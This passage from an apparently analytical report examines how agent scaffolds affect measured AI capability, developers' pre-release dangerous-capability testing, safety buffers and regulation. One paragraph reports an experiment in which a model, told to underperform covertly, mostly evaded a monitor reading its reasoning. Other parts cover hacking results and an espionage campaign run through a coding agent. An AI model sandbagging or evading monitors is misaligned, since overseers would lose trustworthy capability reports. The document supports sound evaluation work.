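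Much of the apparent conflict with the GAIA experiment comes from the baselines, because a good scaffold has less room to improve on a good baseline than on a mediocre one. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds. Starace's ReAct was an unmodified default with different tools.

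The largest reported gains tend to be measured against the weakest baselines. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Guo and colleagues found published scores for GPT-4o that ranged from 13.1% with no agent scaffold to 54.6% with the best one. That difference is a fair measure of what a web scaffold contributes in total, but it is weak evidence of how much a company that already uses a reasonable scaffold would gain by switching.

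Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared three good scaffolds in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* and found no significant difference between them. They introduced faults that slowed down applications made up of many small services, then scored agents by how much of the lost speed they recovered. Three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) each ran in OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code, three times on each of 65 problems, for 1,755 runs. The best and worst scaffolds were only 3.3 points apart on a 100-point scale, averaged over the models. GLM beat DeepSeek by a significant 12.7 points, averaged over the scaffolds.

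Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not prove the scaffolds are equivalent. The averages also hide some variation. Qwen scored 31.8 in OpenCode and 39.4 in Claude Code, while DeepSeek did worse in Claude Code than in any other scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen in Claude Code a profiler, which measures where a running system spends its time. The score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, a bigger gain than any of the models got from switching scaffolds. They ran this version only once, but the three earlier runs had all scored between 37.9 and 40.2, so luck is not an obvious explanation. In nearly half of the runs that scored zero, the agent had written working code that made no measurable difference, usually because it had fixed something other than the real bottleneck. A profiler gives the model new information, whereas swapping one competent coding loop for another gives it much the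 same information as before.

### Fit between model and scaffold

Averages across models can be misleading because a scaffold that works well for one model may work poorly for another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks each require the agent to get a scientific paper's code running and report a result from it. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. That gap is too large to put down to chance, even with so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did better in CORE-Agent, solving 100% of the tasks there and 92.3% in Claude Code.

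The logs give some idea of what went wrong. GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex. Reading a chart worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but it gave the right answer only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code or given up. In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. Opus 4.6 replaced the links, while GPT-5.4, in the same scaffold, looked up the paper's published results on the web and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

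Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, saw a similar pattern in longer projects, such as building a computer game in stages. They ran six models in their own scaffold and in the agent toolkits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. These were the average scores for the three leading companies' models:

| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
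| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |

Opus gained 20.5 points in its developer's toolkit, GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 in its own, and Gemini's score hardly changed. GPT-5.2 ranked above Opus in the researchers' scaffold but far below it in Anthropic's toolkit. Li and colleagues suspect that developers tune their models and toolkits to each other. They also suggest that some other companies train with Anthropic's toolkit in mind, since the Chinese model GLM-4.6 gained 10.6 points in it. This part of the study covered only ten scenarios, so the individual figures are uncertain.

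But a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one. Guo and colleagues looked at the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. Teams that enter a leaderboard have an incentive to tune their scaffolds to it, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. Still, a developer that tested either model only in its own command-line product would have measured a score about 20 points lower than outside teams did.

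### Equal scores on different tasks

Two scaffolds can also get the same total by solving different tasks. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source coding scaffolds on 300 real software issues, using GPT-4o in each. The best scaffold solved 147 issues. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 issues were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model was capable of solving the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another solved.

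Using five scaffolds also means making five attempts. Running the best scaffold five times would probably have solved more than 147 issues too, because repeated sampling raises coverage, but Hao and colleagues do not report that comparison. So some of the 37 additional issues are due to the variety of scaffolds and some to luck. To benefit from either, a user would also need a good verifier to pick out the correct solutions. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

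Nadgir and colleagues found the same thing with newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one scaffold. Most of these results come from single runs, so luck plays some part here too.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used nearly 30,000 runs from a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. This let them separate the effects of scaffold and model somewhat better, because luck is a poor explanation when a scaffold helps many different models with the same task. They estimated an 84% probability that which tasks an agent solves depends more on its scaffold than on its model. The data favoured neither as the larger influence on overall scores. So if a regulator is mainly worried about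 one task, such as a step in building a weapon, an average score from one scaffold is weak evidence that the model cannot do it.

### Tasks and budgets

Scaffolds help more with some kinds of work than with others. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study the failures of a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, and use them to rewrite its scaffold. The rewritten scaffolds averaged 66% across thirteen sets of tasks, compared with 60% for the best of three human-designed methods. The improvement over that method was 12.5 points on exercises with NumPy, a library for numerical computing, but only 1.4 points on issues from Django, a large web framework.

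The rewritten scaffolds mostly added rules, checks and small tools. One rule, for example, required the agent to test a statistical model on data not used to train it. GPT-5-mini could do this, but did not do it reliably without the instruction. A scaffold can easily fix that kind of lapse, but it is less obvious what it could add when the difficulty is understanding a large body of unfamiliar code.

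Published gains also differ because a scaffold may use a larger computing budget. In the Terminal-Bench data, the typical Opus 4.6 run took in 755,000 input tokens in Meta-Harness and 79,000 in Terminus 2, a plainer scaffold. Meta-Harness scored 13.5 points higher, but these figures don't show how much Terminus 2 would have gained from a similar budget. More input does not guarantee a much better result, though. A third scaffold, Mux, used 213,000 tokens and scored only 3.6 points more than Terminus 2.

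Budget is especially important for teams of agents, because every additional agent uses tokens. The best controlled evidence is still the equal-budget experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which teams improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Neither Starace nor Nadgir and colleagues matched budgets this way.

In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 94.9% of the tasks without subagents. When it could run up to one, three, six or nine subagents at once, it solved 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%, respectively. Each task is worth 2.6 points, so there is no sign that subagents helped, but there was also hardly any room for improvement.

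In Starace's experiment, excluding crashes, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct on Level 2 by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models and by a statistically insignificant 2 to 6 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Greater effort does not seem to explain the advantage, since planner-actor-rater averaged 9 tool calls per Level 2 question, compared with 22 for ReAct. ReAct also produced more text and was less likely to reach a correct answer after a tool had failed (38% versus 57%). ReAct may have needed more calls partly because its simulated browser takes several steps to do what a search tool does in one.

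### Noise and rankings

Small experiments can produce large gaps by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service work. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

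There were only 15 tasks, though, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks. If four identical scaffolds each had an even chance of success on each of 15 tasks, the best would beat the worst by about 0.27 on average through luck alone. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which reduces the effect of luck, but the example shows that a gap of this size is weak evidence of a real difference between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant and that the noise was about as large as the spread, which is a reason to run a larger experiment.

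Hardy and colleagues wanted to know when a ranking of models would survive a change of scaffold. They define *inter-scaffold reliability* as the agreement one should expect between the results from two scaffolds, drawn at random, that run the same models on the same n tasks:

ρ = (V_m + V_mt/n) / (V_m + V_mt/n + V_ms + V_e/n)

Each V is a variance. V_m measures how much the models differ overall, and V_mt measures how much their relative strengths change from task to task. V_ms measures fit, which is how much their relative strengths change from scaffold to scaffold. V_e covers everything else, including chance. A value near 1 means both scaffolds would put the models in nearly the same order, and a value near 0 means you could infer almost nothing about one scaffold's order from the other's.

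As tasks are added, every term with an n in it shrinks towards zero, and reliability approaches V_m / (V_m + V_ms). If models differ in fit as much as they differ in overall ability, this limit is 0.5. Ranking models by their average over k scaffolds changes the limit to V_m / (V_m + V_ms/k), so using four scaffolds would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of the benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues used. They are rough because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. A related estimate measures how reliably a benchmark ranks models, given the scaffolds it already has. Even an unlimited supply of tasks would raise this estimate by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and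 only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web.

CORE-Bench came out as the most reliable benchmark even though GPT-5.4's score on a version of it fell 44 points when the scaffold changed. The leaderboard included 34 model configurations on CORE-Bench Hard, from weak to strong, and large differences in ability are hard for a scaffold to reverse. Nadgir and colleagues compared a few of the strongest models, which differ much less. Inter-scaffold reliability is also unaffected by any improvement that a scaffold gives every model equally, because the order of the models stays the same. A benchmark can therefore have high inter-scaffold reliability and still badly understate what all the models can do.

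Hardy and colleagues found that the same benchmarks rank complete systems, each with its model and scaffold fixed, with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Current agent benchmarks are good at comparing systems but a good deal worse at comparing the models inside them, and most reporting rules are about models.

### Whether newer models need scaffolds less

The effects of scaffolds would matter less if scaffolds were becoming obsolete. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep absorbing what scaffolds used to do. Scaffold builders find that a model works better when it plans, calls tools and checks its results, so they write software that makes it do so. Model developers then train the next model to do these things unprompted, and the builders delete the code they no longer need. On this view, AutoGPT failed in 2023 because the models of the time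 couldn't do what its loop required, and Claude Code succeeded in 2025 because models had become capable enough. McAteer expects that scaffolds will eventually serve mostly to manage the user's attention.

If that is right, a simple scaffold should come closer and closer to an elaborate one, and model-level tests should miss less and less. The scores that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, seem to fit:

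| Model | Scaffolds compared | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

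Opus 4.5 scored lowest with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. It scored only 0.8 points higher with OpenHands, which is far more elaborate.

The difference in points would shrink even if scaffolds were as useful as ever, because a model that already solves three quarters of the issues has less left to gain. The last column, calculated from the scores, accounts for this by giving the share of the weakest scaffold's failures that the strongest one eliminated. That share falls much more slowly than the difference in points, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-4o does not fit the pattern. The comparisons also involve different scaffolds and different numbers of them, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more are included. The scores come from public reports with varying settings, so the table is suggestive at best.

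Harder benchmarks do not show the same convergence. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with Terminal-Bench 2.0 results from at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points, and 14 of the models had gaps of at least ten points. GPT-5 varied by 15.7 points, GPT-5.3-Codex by 13.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20.8, and newer models did not clearly vary less than older ones. The gap Starace found for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions is also evidence against absorption, but it is weaker evidence because ReAct used different tools. McAteer cites Harness-Bench, where one model scored between 52.4 and 76.2 on the same 106 tasks depending on the scaffold.

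An experiment that took work away from the scaffold provides better evidence for absorption. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues had built a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. Their original scaffold did nearly all of this itself. When they ran seven models in it on one of the tasks, all seven submitted identical files, so the scores contained no information about the models. They then made the models do the work. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 still got perfect scores, GPT-4o fell to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. Newer models had learned to do what older ones had needed the scaffold for, but they were not completely reliable. Over a larger set of tasks, GPT-5 averaged 0.93 but scored zero on at least one run.

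So absorption seems to happen for any given kind of task, but scaffolds may still matter because people move on to harder tasks as models improve. Starace's results for the Claude models seem to show this process partway through. The scaffold had almost stopped mattering for Opus on Level 1 but still mattered a great deal on Level 2.

Absorption could make the choice of scaffold more important. A model trained in one scaffold may pick up habits that suit that scaffold's tools and instructions, and do worse in others. This would explain why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Anthropic's toolkit on AgencyBench, but not why Opus 4.6 did so badly in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training the same model with and without a particular scaffold.

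Training also cannot give a model all the information it needs. It can teach the model to check its own work, but it can't teach it where a particular application is losing time today. To find that out, the model needs a profiler or a similar tool, and whoever builds the scaffold decides whether to provide one.

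## What developers' tests before release catch and miss

Developers of frontier models usually test a model in a scaffold rather than on its own. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its security experts ran the model in Codex, gave it web access, source code and debuggers, and let it use up to 64 subagents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, describes the results. A rule that requires a report on a model may therefore produce a report on the model and its scaffold together. That report can miss how much more the model could do in a better scaffold that somebody builds later.

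### From threat model to reported result

Elicitation starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause what harm and what currently stops them. OpenAI sets two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack laboratory skills, so it tests for High by having the model find faults in laboratory procedures. Its tests for Critical concern biological design. If the threat model is wrong, the tests measure the wrong skill, whichever scaffold is used.

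Testers also have to account for refusals, because a model that declines to answer looks like one that doesn't know. OpenAI sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes counts refusals as correct answers. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold was 80%, so Astra passed it only when refusals counted as correct.

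Testers also have to give the agent tools. For one protein-design test, OpenAI supplied 5,000 labelled examples, a Python environment and web search. Skilled people then have to spend time tuning the scaffold: they run the agent, read its failed attempts, change the instructions or the loop, and try again. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original study of time horizons, and did less for the others. A determined group of attackers could spend far longer.

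The result can also depend on the inference budget. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack, on a build without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Testers can check for this by plotting the score against the budget to see whether it has levelled off. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so the budget was probably not what limited the model's score.

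Testers must also choose between more attempts and longer ones. For machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported using 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Both options take about 32 hours in total.

The same set of attempts can produce very different scores depending on how the tester combines them. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on ten long hacking scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences, and the lower one when a single failure would expose the attacker.

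Finally, the developer compares the scores with its thresholds and makes a judgement. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. These labels determine which safeguards the model needs, but they depend on every earlier choice in the testing process.

### Why the result is a lower bound

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and warns that different scaffolds, longer runs, or more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more capability. This follows from the definition of the elicitation gap, because a developer can test only some of the systems that people could build.

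Two careful tests of Astra produced very different results. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI's own experts, using Codex with subagents, obtained working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets were different, and Irregular's test environments had no access to the public internet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Still, a report based only on Irregular's tests might have given the model a lower rating.

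A test score is a "lower bound" only on the best score the model could get on that task, and only if the measured score is sound. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. Counting refusals as correct can also make a score too high. And METR has found that agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. A test can therefore understate what a model could score while overstating what somebody could do with it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

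A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it answered wrong on purpose. With the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same monitor caught nearly all such questions. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that its reported scores are too low. But if a model did sandbag, better tools and a larger budget might not reveal it.

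### What reports disclose about the scaffold

OpenAI describes some of Astra's tests in enough detail for a reader to judge them. For the browser and operating-system tests, it names the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the maximum number of subagents and the kinds of tools. It also says that its experts supervised the runs but could not offer ideas or steer the research. That rule suits the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks without human intervention. But OpenAI notes that most research of this kind pairs an agent with a human who suggests targets and steers it away from dead ends. An attacker with the expertise to do this might get more out of Astra than the tests did.

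Other descriptions are less detailed. For ExploitBench, OpenAI lists the files and tools that the agent received and explains how it combined five attempts, but it does not name the scaffold. More generally, OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". The capability assessment does not compare two scaffolds on the same task or report how much engineering time went into tuning. Readers learn that the result is a lower bound but get little help in estimating how far the model's actual capability exceeds it.

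The Future of Life Institute found similar differences a year earlier. It compared what eight developers had published with the elicitation standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Three developers reported relevant methods:

| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets or repeated attempts | Hacking, weapons and alignment tests | Hacking and AI self-improvement tests | Hacking, machine-learning and deception tests |
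| Scaffolding | Hacking tests | "Where relevant", tests not specified | Hacking, machine-learning and deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Prompt engineering | Weapons tests | "Where relevant", tests not specified | Hacking and weapons tests |
| Helpful-only versions | Weapons tests | "Where relevant", tests not specified | Not listed |

For the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), the Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done such work without publishing it. A thorough test before release is especially valuable for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, because they have open weights and their developers cannot withdraw them if somebody finds a much better scaffold.

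A developer can list its test methods without showing that its testers tried hard enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on whether they justified that their elicitation would match the efforts of likely attackers. One company scored 50% on this criterion. It had promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but had not explained why these would be enough or how they related to what an attacker might do.

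The system a developer tests before release can quickly become out of date. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, uses connected applications, can delegate work to subagents and works to a time budget. OpenAI added an appendix to the system card with new tests of how these agents behave. In simulated office work, for instance, it compared Astra in the Codex and dots scaffolds and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour. But the appendix reports no new results for biological and hacking capabilities and refers readers to the original tests of Astra.

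This makes little difference for hacking, since Astra had already reached Critical. In biology, Astra was below the Critical threshold on all four current tests, so a better scaffold could change the rating. It was far below on three of them, but on the fourth, the protein-design test with 5,000 examples, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI's conclusion that the new scaffold would not matter may well be right, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol got almost exactly the same score, which suggests that small changes do not help much. But that conclusion is a judgement, and the appendix contains no measurement to support it.

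### The gap in published research

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a regulator could rely on independent research to check a developer's report. It defines the *publication elicitation gap* as the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would think it was about. For example, researchers might test a small, cheap model without tools and conclude that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease. A doctor who read only the abstract could easily apply that conclusion to much stronger products.

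Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They measured how far each tested model scored below the best one publicly available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Over the 12,668 papers with enough data, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Starace cites a median of 10.85 points over 4,766 papers, evidently from an earlier version of their audit.

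The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated when the tests took place, so they had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who record the date also take more care to choose a current model, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would make the tested models look more outdated than they were. The gap is in the same direction either way, but the larger figure may be too high.

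The index also compares models alone, so it leaves out whatever the tests lost through missing tools or a poor scaffold. Readers often can't work out how much was lost, since only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor show how small shortfalls could compound. If a test captured 90% of a system's capability in each of nine independent respects, it would capture 0.9⁹, or about 39%, overall. They accept that the respects are not really independent. For example, extra computing power can partly make up for a weak scaffold. They did not rerun any of the studies with better systems, so they do not know how many conclusions would change.

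A proposed 13-item checklist for authors covers details such as the model version and the elicitation settings. Much of the same information would help readers of system cards. For now, published research is a poor way to find out what a developer has missed, because most of it uses weaker models than the developer does and describes the set-up less fully.

### Three cases of later capability

Big Sleep, Google's vulnerability-finding agent from 2024, is the oldest of three examples that Goemans and colleagues give of scaffolds that extended what models could do. Google had built both the model and the scaffold, so it was well placed to notice the gain. But other groups also built agents for finding vulnerabilities, and a model's developer might not have known what those agents could do. Two years later, during OpenAI's tests before release, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities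 using the standard Codex scaffold, which meant that a developer could now test routinely for an ability that had once needed a special research project.

The company Poetiq builds scaffolds for models trained by others. Goemans and colleagues cite its results as evidence that performance depends heavily on finding the best scaffold, and that the developer may not find it before release. The example shows that outsiders can improve on a developer's work, but Goemans and colleagues don't say how much Poetiq's scaffold added. Poetiq published its results, so developers could learn of them and test their own models again. They wouldn't have that opportunity if a company kept a similar scaffold private.

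The third example is the Chinese state-sponsored group's espionage campaign of autumn 2025. The group built on Claude Code, which is already a scaffold, and added a further layer of organisation around it. Anthropic could therefore have tested Claude Code thoroughly without testing the system that the group used. Goemans and colleagues do not estimate how much the added layer improved on Claude Code alone. Anthropic, whose model the group was using, later published a report on disrupting the campaign. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have seen the activity.

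Even a developer that runs the model itself may see only fragments of how it is used. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Some software also sends each request separately, with nothing to identify the conversation it belongs to. OpenAI can still check those requests, but one of its monitoring systems for Astra cannot join them into a complete record of what the agent did.

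### Whether the base model sets the ceiling

All of this might matter little if the model itself limits what any scaffold can achieve. A regulator who tracks the strongest models would then already be watching the right thing. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this objection because, as noted earlier, the best-known demonstrations mostly used frontier models.

The tests of Astra give the objection some support. Astra succeeded on ten of 22 hacking challenges that OpenAI designed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges of another kind, while Sol solved 34. Changing the model made a very large difference in both cases, and it is not at all clear that a better scaffold could have raised Sol's scores as much.

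Scaffolding may also have diminishing returns. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, offers the hypothesis that success on a fixed set of tasks rises steeply when a model first gets a few basic tools, and then levels off. After that, further work on the scaffold mostly makes it safer or more convenient. One piece of evidence is that the very simple mini-SWE-agent does well on SWE-bench Verified. The experiments described in the previous section suggest that the plateau comes later on harder tasks. If the hypothesis is right, a developer with a decent scaffold would usually get close to the best results the model could achieve with any scaffold.

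Goemans and colleagues reply that risk also depends on how many people can get near the ceiling. Suppose a model could score at most 80 on a dangerous task with the best possible scaffold, and that a score of 60 indicates enough capability to cause serious harm. At first, only one expert team can build a scaffold that gets past 60. The team then publishes its code, and thousands of people can reach 65. The danger has grown a great deal, although the ceiling is still 80 and a report giving that maximum would still be correct.

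The cost of reaching a given level of performance can also fall because weaker models catch up. Goemans and colleagues note that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who misuse it, but neither measure helps if an open-weight model can do the same job.

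The reply is convincing, but it replaces the claim that scaffolds regularly take models far beyond what a good developer could find. The new claim is about who can reach a known level and what resources they need. That is a reason to keep testing models, since the highest level they can reach still matters, and to report how much skill, time and money each result required.

### Safety buffers and other repairs

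Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities using the best available scaffolds and other additions, and leave a *safety buffer* for ones not yet invented. This means taking protective measures, such as restricting access, before the measured capability reaches the level the developer considers dangerous.

A simple calculation shows how large the buffer has to be. Let g be the gap at release between the developer's score and the best achievable one, r the rate at which the gap grows, and t the time until the next test. The buffer b is large enough if

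b ≥ g + r · t

Suppose a score of 60% would be dangerous, the gap at release is 8 points, it grows by one point a month, and the developer tests again after six months. The buffer should be at least 14 points, so the developer should act at a score of 46%. Testing every three months would reduce the buffer to 11 points, and the developer could wait until the score reached 49%. A buffer that is too large restricts models that would never have become dangerous.

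But nobody knows g or r for most dangerous tasks. In the previous section's experiments, differences between scaffolds ranged from undetectable to more than 40 points. A buffer based on the largest difference would restrict many harmless models, and one based on the smallest would give little protection.

Developers have used rougher versions. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of attempts, and a capability threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, and 22 attempts about 90%. The low bar therefore allowed for attackers who try repeatedly, but it would not help with a task the model always fails until somebody gives it the right tool. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safety measures before a model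 reaches the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework.

Davidson and colleagues thought that developers could use smaller buffers if they monitored how customers used a model and restricted its features when they saw a dangerous improvement. This requires the developer to see what customers are doing, so it does not work for downloaded weights.

Goemans and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to estimate what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the absolute maximum anyone could. Nobody can search every possible system, but a developer could ask two engineers to spend a month and a fixed computing budget trying to make a model as dangerous as possible. If the developer reported those resources, readers could compare them with what a criminal gang or a government might have. Other testers could also repeat the exercise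 to check whether the developer had made a serious effort.

This standard is weak because the same resources achieve more over time. Once a good scaffold's design is public, a beginner can copy in an afternoon what took the original team months, so a result that was true of beginners in January may be false by June. States are also hard to imitate because they can spend more than any tester and may have classified data or know of undisclosed vulnerabilities.

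*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that measuring average performance requires large samples, whereas a few well-resourced attempts can show what is possible. With only a few attempts, people can also step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, though this would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. But a few runs give little evidence of how often the agent would succeed, and a failure may just be bad luck.

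Because a single test goes out of date, Goemans and colleagues also want developers to keep testing models after release. They suggest watching agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, and working with others to learn about malicious uses. A developer could wait until a new scaffold produced a large improvement on a public benchmark, then run its dangerous-capability tests in that scaffold. Updating the report is practical, since OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month. But monitoring public sources misses private scaffolds, including those of most serious attackers.

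Outside partners can find things that the developer did not. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in METR's own. It estimated a time horizon of under an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR thinks Codex was designed for a different style of work, but a test that used only Codex would have given a much lower result on these tasks.

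Outside testers depend heavily on the developer. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and did not verify this independently. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the published report. Testers can also be short of time. The British government's AI Security Institute could not complete its planned agentic tests of how easily Astra's behaviour can be monitored, and said that limited time had made its analysis less deep. Outside testing would be more useful if testers had longer access and could publish without the developer's approval.

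Forecasting could help set the size of a buffer, but it is the least developed of these repairs. METR forecast the time horizons of OpenAI's models about six months ahead. In the past trends it considered, time horizons doubled every seven months or every four. At those rates, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5 hours or 7½ hours in six months. METR allowed for uncertainty in both the starting point and the growth rate, and its pessimistic estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR assumed no major breakthrough in algorithms and no exceptional increase in computing power.

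That forecast mostly concerns new models, but a buffer has to cover improvements to a model already in use. Goemans and colleagues think gains from extra inference compute are the easiest to predict, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between compute and performance. Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict, and gains from restricted data or equipment are harder still. The starting point of a forecast also depends on how well the forecaster elicited the model. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. To forecast how much scaffolds will add to a particular model, researchers would need repeated measurements of that model over time, so developers or outside testers would have to keep testing it after newer models have replaced it.

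## What current laws attach reporting duties to

Existing laws mostly create duties for companies that train large models or sell AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, and someone can build a powerful agent without doing either. A developer has little commercial reason to keep testing a model it has replaced, so whether it does may depend on the law. Someone who builds a better scaffold has just as little reason to tell a regulator about it.

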